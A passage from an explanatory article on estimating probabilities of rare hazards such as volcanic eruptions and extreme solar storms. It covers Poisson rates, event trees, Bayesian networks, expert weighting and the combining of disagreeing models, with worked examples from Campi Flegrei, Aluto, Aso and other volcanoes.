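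Using only the complete 200 years avoids that guess but leaves even less data. The forecast would be 28% if the eruption fell within those years and 11% if it came earlier. How the record starts can also bias the count. If the 500-year record starts with the eruption because its deposit is the oldest found, the volcano has had no eruptions in the 500 years since, and the forecast drops from 13% to 5%.

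In a Poisson model, only the number of eruptions in the window counts, so dating errors matter mainly for eruptions near its edge. If the single eruption has an estimated age of 480 years with a standard error of 50, the chance that it happened before the window opened is about one in three. Averaging the two cases lowers the 50-year forecast to about 10% and extends the interval downwards. Burgos and colleagues found no stated error on the start year for 73% of their first eruptions, so forecasters often can't make this adjustment.

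When eruptions cluster, a record contains less independent information than its length suggests. If ten eruptions in 5,000 years came in five close pairs, treating them as ten separate events gives a rate interval whose upper end is 2.8 times its lower end, while treating them as five clusters raises that ratio to 4.3. Clustering also means that during a long quiet spell the chance of any eruption in the next 50 years is about 5% rather than 10%, because a new cluster has to begin first. Just after the first eruption of a pair, the chance is far higher than 10%.

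If the rate may change, the interval widens at both ends. If the rate over the next 50 years is equally likely to be half or double the past average, the 13% forecast becomes 15%, with an interval of about 1% to 46%. The evidence for large changes in the global eruption rate is weak. Rougier and colleagues accept that volcanoes at high latitudes erupted more as the ice sheets melted, but most of the eruptions they use are from the last 2,000 years. A single volcano's rate can change much more than the global rate, because a new supply of magma or a blocked conduit affects all its later eruptions.

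Adding analogue volcanoes can raise or lower the estimate and make the interval much too narrow. If a set of similar volcanoes has had 20 major eruptions in a combined 20,000 years, pooling them fully with the original volcano gives a 50-year probability of 5%, with an interval of 3.5% to 7%. But that interval describes the average volcano in the group. *Regional variability in the frequency and magnitude of large explosive volcanic eruptions* (Sheldrake and Caricchi, 2017) shows that the relationship between frequency and size differs between volcano types and volcanic arcs, so full pooling is hard to defend. Giving the analogues a tenth of their full weight produces the fourth prior in the table, 2 eruptions in 2,000 years, and an interval of 2% to 12%. A hierarchical model estimates that weight from how much the volcanoes in the group differ, which works well only if the group has had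 enough eruptions to show the differences.

### Very large eruptions worldwide

Using eruptions from the whole world gives a larger sample, but the errors in the catalogue remain. Rougier and colleagues began with 1,379 eruptions from the last 100,000 years. For each size class below magnitude 7.5, they plotted the cumulative count, judged by eye when the record became complete, and discarded the older eruptions in that class. This removed a large share of the data, but they preferred a wider interval to an estimate that was too low.

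They then fitted a smooth curve across the size classes, so that data on the more common eruptions helped to estimate the rate of the rarest. For magnitude 7 and above, they obtained a return period of 1,200 years (95% interval 680 to 2,100), which corresponds to an 8% chance in the next century (about 5% to 14%). For magnitude 8 eruptions, called super-eruptions, the return period was 17,000 years (5,200 to 48,000), or about a 0.6% chance per century (0.2% to 1.9%).

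The magnitude 8 figure depends heavily on the curve. The catalogue has only four eruptions between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5 in 100,000 years, about a third of what the curve implies. Rougier and colleagues think up to eight more remain unidentified, and their model treats the recorded number as a minimum. An earlier study used only eruptions of magnitude 8 or more, 42 of them over 36 million years, and put the return period between 45,000 and 714,000 years. It probably missed many old eruptions. However, if super-eruptions have different causes from smaller ones, the smaller ones are a poor guide to their frequency, and Rougier and colleagues acknowledge that their smoothing would then be inappropriate.

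The way scientists round magnitudes can change the estimate. They often round to whole numbers, so an eruption of magnitude 6.7 may be recorded as 7.0. A class running from 7 to 8 then gains more eruptions rounded up to 7 than it loses to rounding up to 8, because smaller eruptions are more common. Rougier and colleagues centred their classes on the whole numbers to avoid this. Sheldrake and Caricchi used the same version of the database with classes that began at whole numbers, and their results imply a return period of about 420 years for magnitude 7. That figure lies well outside the 95% interval given by Rougier and colleagues, which covers sampling error but not a different choice of classes. Rougier and colleagues suspect that rounding explains part of the difference between the two estimates.

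The risk researcher Lara Mani gave a higher figure, now widely known, in a University of Cambridge press release about a 2022 article in *Nature*. She said that ice cores suggest a "one-in-six chance" of a magnitude 7 eruption in the next hundred years. Popular Science's *Geologists* gives the underlying rate as one eruption every 625 years, twice as often as scientists had thought.

Lin, Svensson and colleagues (2022) report a matching rate in *Magnitude, frequency and climate forcing of global volcanism*. They measured volcanic sulfate in three ice cores from Greenland and three from Antarctica, covering the period from 60,000 to 9,000 years ago. By matching layers between the two ice sheets, they identified 85 eruptions that left sulfate at both poles. They estimated that 69 of these released more sulfur than the magnitude 7 eruption of Tambora, Indonesia, in 1815. They could not match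 the layers for about 8,000 years of the period, which left 43,000 usable years and a rate of 1.6 such eruptions per thousand years.

At that rate, the expected number of eruptions per century is 0.16, or about one every six centuries. The Poisson probability of at least one eruption in a century is slightly lower, at 15%. With 69 events, sampling error is small, and the Jeffreys prior gives a 90% interval of 12% to 18% for this probability.

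The larger uncertainty is about what the ice cores measure. Sulfur output is only loosely related to erupted mass, and Lin and colleagues say they cannot derive an eruption's explosivity index directly from the ice. The choice of period also matters. Lin and colleagues cite one ice-core record with about one eruption larger than Tambora per thousand years during the Holocene, and another with five of similar or greater size in the last 2,500 years. Those rates would give probabilities of about 10% and 18% for at least one such eruption in a century.

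"One in six" is therefore better understood as the chance of an eruption that releases more sulfur than Tambora, which is arguably more useful to anyone worried about global cooling and harvests. The 8% from the geological record more closely fits the definition of a magnitude 7 eruption, which is based on mass.

### Extreme solar storms

Forecasts of extreme solar storms rest on even fewer events. The usual benchmark is the Carrington event of 1859, when an eruption on the Sun caused an exceptionally strong disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field. If no storm has matched it since, and we count it as one event in 167 years, the Jeffreys prior gives an 8% chance of another within ten years. If we start the record just after it, with no events in 167 years, the chance is 3%.

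Pete Riley and Jeffrey Love (2017) used the strengths of many smaller storms to estimate the rate of the largest. They estimated a ten-year probability of 10.3%, with a 95% interval of 0.9% to 18.7%, if storm strengths follow a power law, in which extreme values are relatively common. With a lognormal distribution, in which extreme values are rarer, they obtained 3.0% (0.6% to 9.0%). David Moriña and colleagues (2019) modelled the gaps between storms instead and estimated 0.46% to 1.88%. Data on more small storms would narrow each of these intervals, but the estimates differ mostly because they extend the pattern in different ways to a size that scientists have hardly ever observed.

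### How long a lava dome keeps growing

Forecasters can use a short record to estimate both whether an eruption will begin and how long it will last. Lava domes are mounds of thick lava that pile up over a vent and can collapse into pyroclastic flows, so people nearby need to know whether to expect months or decades of danger. Wolpert, Ogburn and Calder (2016), in *The Longevity of Lava Dome Eruptions*, compiled 177 dome eruptions, including 14 that were still going on in March 2015. They kept the unfinished eruptions, treating their durations so far as lower limits, because leaving them out would have removed many of the longest.

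Most dome eruptions end within a few years, but a few last for generations. Wolpert and colleagues describe this with a generalised Pareto distribution. For an eruption that has already lasted s years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

(1 + t/(β + s))⁻ᵅ,

where α and β are parameters estimated from the data. Their best single fit to all 177 eruptions has α at about 0.65 and β at about 0.70 years. With those values, a new eruption has a 17% chance of lasting ten years. One that has lasted 1.5 years has a 33% chance of lasting ten more, and one that has lasted 19.7 years has a 77% chance. If eruptions ended at a constant rate, their age would make no difference.

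The eruptions of Sinabung in Indonesia and Soufrière Hills on the Caribbean island of Montserrat had reached those two ages in March 2015. For the final forecasts, Wolpert and colleagues let α and β depend on the silica content of the magma, and drew 1,000 sets of parameter values from the second-order distribution to show how uncertain the forecasts were. The probability that the eruption would continue for another ten years had a mean of 33.7% at Sinabung, with a 90% range of 17.8% to 49.8%. At Soufrière Hills, the mean was 75.5%, with a range of 64.8% to 84.2%. Wolpert and colleagues attribute the narrower range mainly to the greater age of the eruption. Age has this effect because an error of a few months in β barely changes the result of the formula when s is nearly 20 years.

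The choice of distribution matters more than these ranges indicate. Of the 30 eruptions with the most silica-rich magma, 29 had ended, all within ten years, and an exponential distribution fitted those 29 well. The other, at Santa María in Guatemala, was still going after 92 years. Under that fit, the chance of any one eruption lasting that long is about 3 in 100 trillion. An analyst who used only the completed eruptions would have seen nothing wrong in the fit or the interval.

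The forecasts also depend on what counts as one eruption. Wolpert and colleagues count episodes of dome growth as one eruption if the pause between them is under two years or if unrest continues throughout, so they treat Merapi in Indonesia as having erupted continuously since 1768. Soufrière Hills was quiet in March 2015, and they stress that their forecast applies only if the eruption had paused, not ended. If there was a 20% chance that it had already ended, the probability of ten more years falls from 75.5% to about 60%, which is below the published range.

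## Estimating the probability during unrest

A rate estimated from past eruptions barely changes from month to month, but a restless volcano can produce new evidence every hour. Forecasters have to turn earthquake counts, gas readings and measurements of the ground into a probability, often at a volcano where nobody has recorded the signs that come before an eruption. Most methods break the problem into smaller questions, then combine the answers and their uncertainties.

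### The event tree

*Operational eruption forecasting at high-risk volcanoes* (Selva, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2012) describes a forecasting system for Campi Flegrei based on the event tree, a method that Christopher Newhall and Richard Hoblitt set out in 2002. The probability of each step in the tree is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end.

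The table follows one path at an invented volcano where unrest has already begun. The path ends with the death of someone who lives 10 km from the crater.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Magma is causing the unrest | 50% | 50% |
| The magma erupts | 40% | 20% |
| The eruption reaches VEI 3 but not VEI 4 | 20% | 4% |
| It produces a pyroclastic flow | 35% | 1.4% |
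| The flow heads towards the town | 30% | 0.42% |
| It travels at least 10 km | 20% | 0.084% |
| The resident is still in town | 50% | 0.042% |
| The flow kills the resident | 95% | 0.040% |

The result is about 1 in 2,500. To get the resident's total risk from pyroclastic flows, the forecaster would add the probabilities of the paths for smaller and larger eruptions.

The 35% is roughly the share of VEI 3 eruptions since 1900 that produced pyroclastic flows, and the 20% comes from the distances that past flows travelled. The probabilities for the first two steps depend mostly on current instrument readings at this volcano, so they change fastest during a crisis.

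The more often unrest ends without an eruption, the less it should raise the probability of one. Suppose a volcano has erupted 10 times in 500 years, always after unrest, and has had 10 other episodes of unrest without an eruption. New unrest then raises the probability of eruption from 2% a year to 50%. If there had been 90 such episodes instead of 10, the probability would rise only to 10%. Forecasts based on published cases tend to be too high, because unrest that doesn't lead to an eruption often goes unreported.

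### A distribution for each branch

An event tree with a single number on each branch doesn't show how well the forecasters know that number. *BET_EF* (Marzocchi, Sandri and Selva, 2008) introduced a Bayesian version in which each branch has a second-order distribution. Its branches cover unrest, magma, eruption, vent location and eruption size. The Campi Flegrei system uses the first three and forecasts one month ahead.

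For each branch, the forecasters choose a best guess m and a number Λ for how many observations the guess is worth. These give a beta prior with parameters m(Λ + 1) and (1 − m)(Λ + 1). They then add the past counts to these parameters. Selva and colleagues set Λ to 1, the most uncertain setting, for all three branches. With data up to the end of 2009, and no anomalies at the volcano, they obtained the following distributions.

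| Branch | Best guess | Past data | Distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest begins within a month | 50% | 7.4 of 306 months | Beta(8.4, 299.6) | 2.7% |
| Magma is the cause | 50% | None used | Beta(1, 1) | 50% |
| The magma erupts | 33% | 0 of 3.7 episodes | Beta(0.67, 5.03) | 12% |

The count of 7.4 episodes includes weak ones as fractions. Scientists still disagree about whether magma or hot water caused the unrest since 1981, so Selva and colleagues used no past data for the second branch. For the third, they started from similar calderas, where about one episode of unrest in six had ended in eruption. Assuming that magma causes half of all episodes, they doubled this to one in three magmatic episodes. Under the same assumption, 3.7 of the 7.4 episodes were magmatic, and none of these led to an eruption.

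When the instruments detect an anomaly, the system uses their readings instead of these background figures. A panel of about 30 experts chose the measurements and thresholds. Up to five earthquakes a day above magnitude 0.8 count as normal, more than fifteen count as anomalous, and numbers in between count as partly anomalous. The strongest anomaly sets the probability of unrest. Signs such as tremor, deep earthquakes and acid gases then raise the probability that magma is involved, while accelerating earthquakes and steam explosions raise the probability of an eruption.

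Each sign has a weight, and z is the sum of the weights of the anomalies. The probability rises with z along a curve such as 1 − a exp(−bz). If a is 0.8 and b is 0.5, for example, the mean probability is 20% with no anomalies, 71% when z is 2 and 89% when z is 4. The distribution around the mean remains wide because nobody has measured an eruption at Campi Flegrei with modern instruments.

Forecasters use one Dirichlet distribution for the location of the vent and another for the size of the eruption. This distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. Past vents, cracks in the ground and the positions of new earthquakes can inform the location. For size, a common starting point is the worldwide record, in which eruptions at each step up the VEI scale are about one-sixth as frequent as those at the step below.

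Selva and colleagues also ran their system on the unrest of 1982 to 1984, which led to the evacuation of about 40,000 people from the town of Pozzuoli but did not end in an eruption. From mid-1982, the mean probability that magma was moving was about 70%, and the probability of an eruption within a month was about 20%. The eruption probability peaked at nearly 40% between June and September 1983 and fell to about 10% in late 1984.

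If the probability of an eruption had been 20% in each of 24 independent months, the chance of no eruption would have been only 0.5%, and its absence would seem to be strong evidence that the figure was too high. If all 24 months instead shared one unknown frequency, with a wide distribution averaging 20% (Beta(0.4, 1.6)), the chance would have been about 31%, so the absence of an eruption would not be surprising. With that distribution, forecasters should also have lowered the probability as months passed without an eruption, unless the readings kept getting worse.

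### How uncertainty grows along the tree

To estimate the uncertainty in the probability of a whole path through the tree, a computer draws one value from the distribution for each branch on the path and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the products form the distribution for the path. In the background forecast for Campi Flegrei, that distribution has a mean of 0.16% a month, and its 90th percentile, 0.4%, is 100 times its 10th percentile, 0.004%.

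The mean and the spread can also be calculated by hand. The means multiply, so 2.7% × 50% × 12% gives 0.16%. For the spread, let r be a branch's standard deviation divided by its mean. If errors in the branches are independent, the relative spread R of the product satisfies

1 + R² = (1 + r₁²)(1 + r₂²)(1 + r₃²).

At Campi Flegrei, r is 0.34 for unrest, 0.58 for magma and 1.06 for eruption, which gives R = 1.47. The product always has a larger relative spread than any of its branches, because each factor on the right is greater than 1. The common shortcut of taking the square root of the sum of the squared relative spreads gives 1.25 here, which is too low because the spreads are large.

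The formula also shows that better evidence would help most on how often magma erupts once it starts to move. Knowing this exactly would reduce R from 1.47 to 0.70, while knowing the frequency of unrest exactly would reduce it only to 1.35.

Correlated errors in the branch probabilities change both the mean and the spread of their product. Suppose each of three branches has a true probability of either 30% or 70%, both equally likely, so that each has a mean of 50%. If the errors are independent, the product has a mean of 12.5% and a relative spread of 0.75. All three branches have a one in eight chance of being at 70%, which would make the product 34%.

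Now suppose that all three estimates depend on the same reading of the ground movement, so that they are all high or all low. The product is then either 34% or 2.7%, with equal probability. Its mean rises to 18.5%, and its relative spread to 0.85. A forecaster who multiplied the three means would still report 12.5%, a third too low.

Errors can also offset each other. The Campi Flegrei calculation assumes in two branches that magma causes half of all unrest. If the true share were a quarter, the probability for the magma branch would halve, but the probability for the eruption branch would nearly triple, to 35%, because the eruptions in the worldwide record would have come from fewer magmatic episodes, and fewer magmatic episodes at Campi Flegrei would have ended without an eruption. The monthly probability would rise from 0.16% to about 0.24%. Sampling the two branch probabilities independently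 misses this connection.

### Aluto, a volcano with no recorded eruption

Aluto, a caldera in Ethiopia, has shown signs of unrest, and between 200,000 and 300,000 people live within about 20 km of its centre. Tierz, Clarke and colleagues built an event tree for it in *Event Trees and Epistemic Uncertainty in Long‐Term Volcanic Hazard Assessment*, although there were no historical eruptions to count. They estimated the probability of an eruption of silica-rich magma in the next 50 years from ash layers in lake sediments, deposits on land, a count of old vents and expert judgement.

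The lake sediments alone gave probabilities from 2% to 35%. Eruptions came about every 113 years during active spells, but in one quiet spell they were about 1,700 years apart. Because the lake record does not cover the last 2,000 years, nobody knows which kind of spell Aluto is in now. The vents gave 7%, the deposits 10% to 14%, and the experts 30%.

Tierz and colleagues treated every value from 2% to 35% as equally likely. This range covers the whole distribution, whereas a 5th-to-95th-percentile interval would run from about 4% to 34%. The mean is 19%, higher than most of the separate estimates. The distribution also excludes values above 35%, even though the return period for active spells is itself an estimate.

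The wide range for the probability of an eruption makes probabilities further along the tree much more uncertain. When Tierz and colleagues included only the uncertainty about eruption size and about whether an eruption would produce a pyroclastic flow, their 90% interval for the chance of a flow within 50 years was 5% to 16%. Adding the uncertainty about whether an eruption would occur widened it to 2% to 23%.

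Estimates of eruption size also differed. Those based on experts' answers put the share of eruptions reaching VEI 3 but not VEI 4 between 25% and 78%, while those based on sets of 50 or 100 similar volcanoes put it between 1% and 9%. The tree uses a mean of 23%, which lies between the two ranges. Nobody has observed an eruption of Aluto's unusually runny silica-rich magma, so it is hard to say whether the experts or the similar volcanoes are the better guide.

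### Reasoning from readings to causes

An event tree runs forwards from unrest to its consequences, while a Bayesian network can also infer the likely cause of the readings. Its arrows run from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every state of its cause. When a reading comes in, Bayes' rule is used to update the probability of the hidden cause, which in turn updates the forecast.

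Suppose there is a 20% chance that magma has intruded under a volcano. High sulphur dioxide has a 60% chance of appearing if magma has intruded and a 5% chance if it has not, so detecting it multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 12. Low-frequency earthquakes have a 50% chance of occurring with an intrusion and a 10% chance without one, so detecting them multiplies the odds by 5. Detecting both signs raises the odds from 1:4 to 15:1, which is a probability of 94%.

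That calculation assumes that the two signs are independent once the cause is known. If they tend to occur together for other reasons, seeing both is weaker evidence. If they overlapped as much as these percentages allow, both would appear in 50% of cases with an intrusion and 5% of cases without one. The odds would rise only tenfold, and the probability would be 71%. The absence of a sign is also evidence, though often weak. For example, groundwater can absorb sulphur gases for months, as it did at Mount St. Helens before the 1980 eruption. Finding no gas here would lower the probability of an intrusion only from 20% to about 10%.

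Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*, used a network for Soufrière Hills, which had stopped erupting in February 2010. In October 2013, they asked experts about four periods in which it might restart, from less than a year to more than thirty years. They based the prior on the long-term behaviour of dome-building volcanoes, which either erupt and rest for similar lengths of time or rest for far longer than they erupt. They then used current readings to update the odds. The experts largely agreed about the readings but disagreed about which long-term pattern the volcano was following, and more monitoring would not have settled that disagreement quickly.

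The 1976 crisis on Guadeloupe can be used to test how a network might have helped. In *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77*, Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues (2014) compared interpreting uncertain signs with medical diagnosis. Before the crisis, instruments recorded about 15 earthquakes a month. The paper's timeline lists 3,189 recorded from 24 July 1975 to 7 July 1976, of which people felt 64. Scientists warned the prefect in November 1975 that the unrest could lead to an eruption.

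The network gave separate probabilities for a magmatic eruption, a steam-driven eruption and no eruption. Hincks and colleagues repeatedly drew its inputs from the experts' distributions to obtain a mean, a median and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile at each stage. At the height of the crisis, a magma intrusion looked probable and the chance of a magmatic eruption was well above normal, though very uncertain. This result supports the scientists who were worried in 1976, but it is weaker evidence that the network would have performed well at the time, because the experts who supplied its probabilities knew how the crisis had ended.

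Networks can also produce implausibly precise numbers. *Santorini unrest 2011–2012* describes one built for urgent advice about the Greek island. Given uncertain gas readings, no inflation and only background earthquakes, the network gave a 99.98% probability that magma was not involved and a 0.00003% probability, or 3 in 10 million, of an explosive eruption. Multiplying several judgements can produce a figure that small, but nobody has enough experience of such volcanoes to check it.

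### Weighting experts by their performance

Event trees and networks both rely heavily on experts, who may disagree and are often overconfident. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. A seed question might be how many VEI 3 eruptions a catalogue lists for a region and period. Experts give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile for each quantity they estimate.

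Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the answers below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. If sᵢ is the observed share in each range and pᵢ the expected one, the calibration score for N questions is

C = Pr(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck. A second score, for information, is higher when an expert's distributions are narrower. The two scores multiplied together give the expert's weight, and anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The organisers then average the experts' distributions for the real questions using these weights.

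Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten seed questions. Anna's ranges contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true values, which gives her a calibration score of 0.68. Ben's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fall outside his 90% intervals, and his score is 0.002. Even if Ben's information score is twice Anna's because his intervals are narrow, he gets only about 0.5% of the weight.

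The example also shows why critics worry about small sets of seed questions. If two more answers had fallen inside Ben's intervals, giving 2, 3, 3 and 2, his calibration score would have been 0.10 and his share of the weight 23%. The answers to two questions about past eruptions could therefore noticeably change the forecast.

Cooke's supporters reply that equal weighting is also a choice, and that it ignores clear signs of overconfidence. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two approaches in 33 studies. They calculated the performance weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and information, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. They did better because they produced narrower distributions, although equal weights were better calibrated on the test questions.

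This comparison doesn't show whether skill on the seed questions transfers to the target questions. Every question in it had a known answer, whereas the target may be the chance of an eruption unlike any in the record. Organisers can make transfer more plausible by choosing seed questions close to the target, such as the outcomes of past unrest at similar volcanoes, but for the rarest events there may be no close questions.

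Selva and colleagues had their experts vote anonymously for the peers who best understood Campi Flegrei, and used the votes as weights instead of scoring the experts on seed questions. The experts also chose measurements and thresholds rather than giving probabilities, which many volcanologists find unfamiliar. Weighting by votes gave similar medians to equal weighting but narrower distributions. Because the experts weren't tested on questions with known answers, the narrower distributions could reflect either greater knowledge or opinions shared among well-regarded colleagues.

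### Aso and probabilities near one in a billion

The Aso-4 eruption in Japan, 89,500 years ago, was one of the largest of the last 100,000 years, at about magnitude 8. A team of volcanologists used a Bayesian network to estimate the chance that Aso will produce another eruption that large within a century. An electricity company funded the work but did not take part in it. The question matters for nuclear sites, where regulators consider events with probabilities around one in ten million a year.

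The network compares uncertain estimates of the volume of magma that Aso-4 erupted and the volume that Aso could erupt now. The Aso-4 estimate has a mean of about 500 cubic kilometres and a range of roughly 210 to 1,200. The current volume depends on how many reservoirs Aso has, how large they are and whether they hold the silica-rich magma that feeds such eruptions. The two distributions barely overlap. Only 73 of 20 million random draws of the current volume fell in the overlap, so the team sampled that region separately.

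The team's reference calculation, which used the judgements of five international experts, gave a mean probability of 2.8 in a billion per century, with a standard deviation of 6.7 in a billion and a 95th percentile of 19 in a billion. With the judgements of seven Japanese experts, the distributions did not overlap, which implied a probability well below one in a trillion.

The choice of model strongly affected these figures. The experts disagreed about whether Aso has two reservoirs or three. Treating three as certain raised the mean to 62 in a billion, more than three times the 95th percentile of the reference calculation. The network also treats the properties of the reservoirs as independent. If silica-rich magma in one made it more likely in the others, the chance that all were full of it would rise, just as correlated errors raised the product in the event tree.

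Counting one eruption of this size in 300,000 years gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000 per century, roughly 100,000 times the network's figure. The team rejects that rate because Aso's magma has changed since Aso-4 and is now mostly poor in silica. This is a good reason to expect a much lower probability, but when an estimate is as small as the network's, the chance that the model is wrong can matter more than any uncertainty within it. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the counting rate still applies would add about 3 in 10 million, over a hundred times the network's mean.

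### Forecasting the time of an eruption

Some volcanoes show signals that speed up as an eruption approaches. The failure forecast method extrapolates the acceleration to the moment when the rate of the signal would become infinite, which forecasters take as the eruption time. If x is the rate of earthquakes or ground movement, the method assumes

dx/dt = A xᵅ,

where A and α are constants estimated from the data. When α is 2, the inverse rate, 1/x, falls to zero in a straight line. Suppose a volcano has 20, 25, 33 and 50 earthquakes a day on four successive days. The inverse rates are about 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02, so the line reaches zero two days later.

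Real signals stop and start, but a straight line gives one date with no indication of its reliability. *Volcanic eruption time forecasting using a stochastic enhancement* adds random noise to the equation, which gives a distribution of possible eruption times. If the inverse rate in the example drifts down by 0.01 a day, with random daily changes that have a standard deviation of 0.005, the chance of it reaching zero is about 3% within one day, 57% within two and 91% within three.

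These percentages assume that the acceleration will continue until the volcano erupts. If the forecasters think there is a 40% chance that the magma will stall first, the probability of an eruption within three days falls from 91% to about 55%. The method therefore works best as part of an event tree, where another branch covers no eruption. The constants A and α are also uncertain, especially with only four days of data, so the distribution should be wider.

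### Learning warning signs from other volcanoes

Machine-learning forecasts use patterns in seismic records instead of equations for the physics. Developers cut the record into windows, perhaps two days long, and calculate hundreds of features from each, such as the strength of the shaking and how quickly it changes. They mark the windows that came just before an eruption and train many simple classifiers, often decision trees, to distinguish those windows from the rest. The alert score for a new window is the share of classifiers that label it pre-eruptive.

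The score still has to be converted into a probability. Windows before eruptions are so rare that developers often discard most of the other windows during training, which inflates the score. Suppose a record of 3,000 days has 10 pre-eruptive days, and a classifier trained on equal numbers of pre-eruptive and other days gives a new day a score of 90%. Even if the score is accurate for the balanced sample, correcting for the true proportions lowers the probability to about 3%. That is still about nine times the volcano's average, but an official who took the 90% literally would overestimate the probability about thirtyfold.

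Few volcanoes have enough recorded eruptions to train a forecasting model on their own. In *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting at data scarce volcanoes*, Alberto Ardid and colleagues (2025) combined seismic records from 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes. On volcanoes it had not been trained on, their model was about as accurate as models trained on the target volcano, and more accurate than a forecast based on the strength of the shaking alone.

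This is some of the best evidence so far that warning signs can transfer between volcanoes. Forecasters can also use these signs at a newly restless volcano before its first recorded eruption. But 41 eruptions at 24 volcanoes provide fewer than 41 independent tests, because eruptions at one volcano often resemble each other. Developers should resample whole volcanoes to calculate an uncertainty interval for the accuracy, because treating thousands of overlapping windows as separate observations would make the interval far too narrow. Tests on past records also can't fully replace a trial on new data, such as the one scientists have run at Whakaari in New Zealand.

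### Bias in the forecasting team

A well-designed tree or network still depends on the people who supply its numbers. During a crisis they are tired, they know a false alarm will do harm, and they hear each other's opinions all day. If a senior colleague gives an estimate early, the others may move theirs towards it. The resulting agreement makes the probability look better known than it is, and the errors in different branches become correlated.

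Selva and colleagues tried to limit this pressure by fixing the rules while Campi Flegrei was quiet. Their experts met five times over about five years, discussed the evidence openly and gave their judgements in private. During a crisis, their system would apply the agreed thresholds to the new data, and anyone could trace why the probability had changed. The volcano might still behave in a way the rules do not cover, so the system is meant to support a crisis team, not replace it.

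The experts' choices were scattered at first and converged over the five sessions. The experts may have learned from the evidence or grown used to the group's opinion. Private voting only partly limits the group's influence, since people remember the discussion when they vote. Recording each expert's answers before any discussion would show how much of the final agreement was there from the start.

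A team can also check its forecast by arguing for higher and lower values on every branch of the event tree. Users of event trees have found that this can change the final probability by more than a factor of ten, though the change usually stays within a factor of ten under assumptions they consider realistic. If the team publishes a much narrower interval than that, it should be able to point to the data that justify it.

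## Combining models that disagree and allowing for shared error

An observatory may have several probabilities for the same eruption, such as one from a count of past eruptions, one from an event tree and one from similar volcanoes. Their average can serve as the forecast probability, but it doesn't show how much the models disagree. To represent that disagreement, forecasters can treat each model's probability as an estimate of the long-run frequency and fit a second-order distribution to the estimates.

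### From several probabilities to one distribution

Let model i give a probability φᵢ and carry a weight wᵢ, with weights that add up to 1. The weighted mean and variance are

m = Σ wᵢφᵢ and v = Σ wᵢ(φᵢ − m)².

Marzocchi and colleagues then take the beta distribution with the same mean and variance. Its two parameters are

a = m[m(1 − m)/v − 1] and b = (1 − m)[m(1 − m)/v − 1].

Suppose five equally weighted models put the chance of an eruption next year at 2%, 5%, 8%, 15% and 20%. Their mean is 10%, and they differ from it by −8, −5, −2, 5 and 10 percentage points. The average squared difference is 43.6, or 0.00436 when the probabilities are written as fractions. The expression in square brackets is then 19.6, which gives roughly Beta(1.96, 17.7) and a 90% interval of about 2% to 23%.

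The parameters also show that the models together provide about as much information as a 20-year record with two eruptions, so a few decades of new observations would outweigh the models. Forecasters can add those years to a and b as they would with any beta prior, provided the models have not already used that data.

The beta distribution is convenient because it stays between 0 and 1 and usually has a single peak, but nothing about volcanoes requires it. Marzocchi and Montanari accept that a badly chosen curve can cause an ontological error, but reply that a forecaster who reports only the mean makes a far stronger assumption, that the frequency is exactly 10%. Using the five values without a curve is also risky because, as Marzocchi and colleagues pointed out in an earlier draft of their article, the true value may lie in a gap between the models' values, above the highest or below the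 lowest.

In the ideal case, the true frequency and the five models' values would be six independent draws from one distribution. The true frequency would then be equally likely to take any of the six places in order of size, so it would fall below or above all five models' values one time in three. With 15 models the chance is 2 in 16. *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, a paper on earthquake hazard by Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, gives a matching figure of about 13%. The fitted beta distribution puts only 14% of its probability outside the range of the five models, partly because it treats a mean and variance calculated from five numbers as exact. Dividing the sum of squared differences by four instead of five, the usual correction for a small sample, widens the interval slightly, to between 1.3% and 24.5%.

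A distribution with a single peak can also be wrong. Marzocchi and colleagues fitted beta distributions to the probabilities of strong shaking given by the 7,200 variants of California's statewide earthquake model. The fit was very good for Los Angeles but poor for Redding, where the probabilities fell into two separate groups. Marzocchi and colleagues leave the choice of distribution to the analyst, who should use one with two peaks if they think no sensible model would fall in the gap. If they think the variants merely represent two extremes, they can keep the beta, which also gives probability to the values in between.

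The same choice arises at the poorly understood volcano whose three models gave 1%, 4% and 40%. Matching the mean and variance of these values gives Beta(0.46, 2.6), with an interval from 0.05% to 54%. This curve is highest at zero, although no model gave zero, and it spreads probability between 4% and 40%, where no model gave a value. With only three models, it may be more honest to show the three values than the curve.

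### Two meanings of a weight

Earthquake specialists often build their sets of models with a logic tree. Each fork is a choice between alternatives, such as different equations for how shaking weakens with distance, and each path through the tree is one complete model. Each alternative has a weight, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva use a small tree for the Italian cities of Cosenza and Bologna, in which five models of earthquake rates and three shaking equations make 15 paths.

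In the traditional reading, that weight is the probability that the path is the right one, so the list of paths must be complete. Marzocchi and colleagues prefer the ensemble reading, in which the weight measures relative forecasting skill and the list can be incomplete.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva use coins to show that an average of several models' probabilities need not be the long-run frequency. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads 30% and 40% of the time, and Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks a boy at random and then one of his coins at random before every toss, heads will come up 54% of the time in the long run. But if the same unknown coin is used throughout, the long-run frequency will be 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, and never 54%. A volcano is like the second case, because its unknown eruption frequency does not switch from one model's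 value to another's each year.

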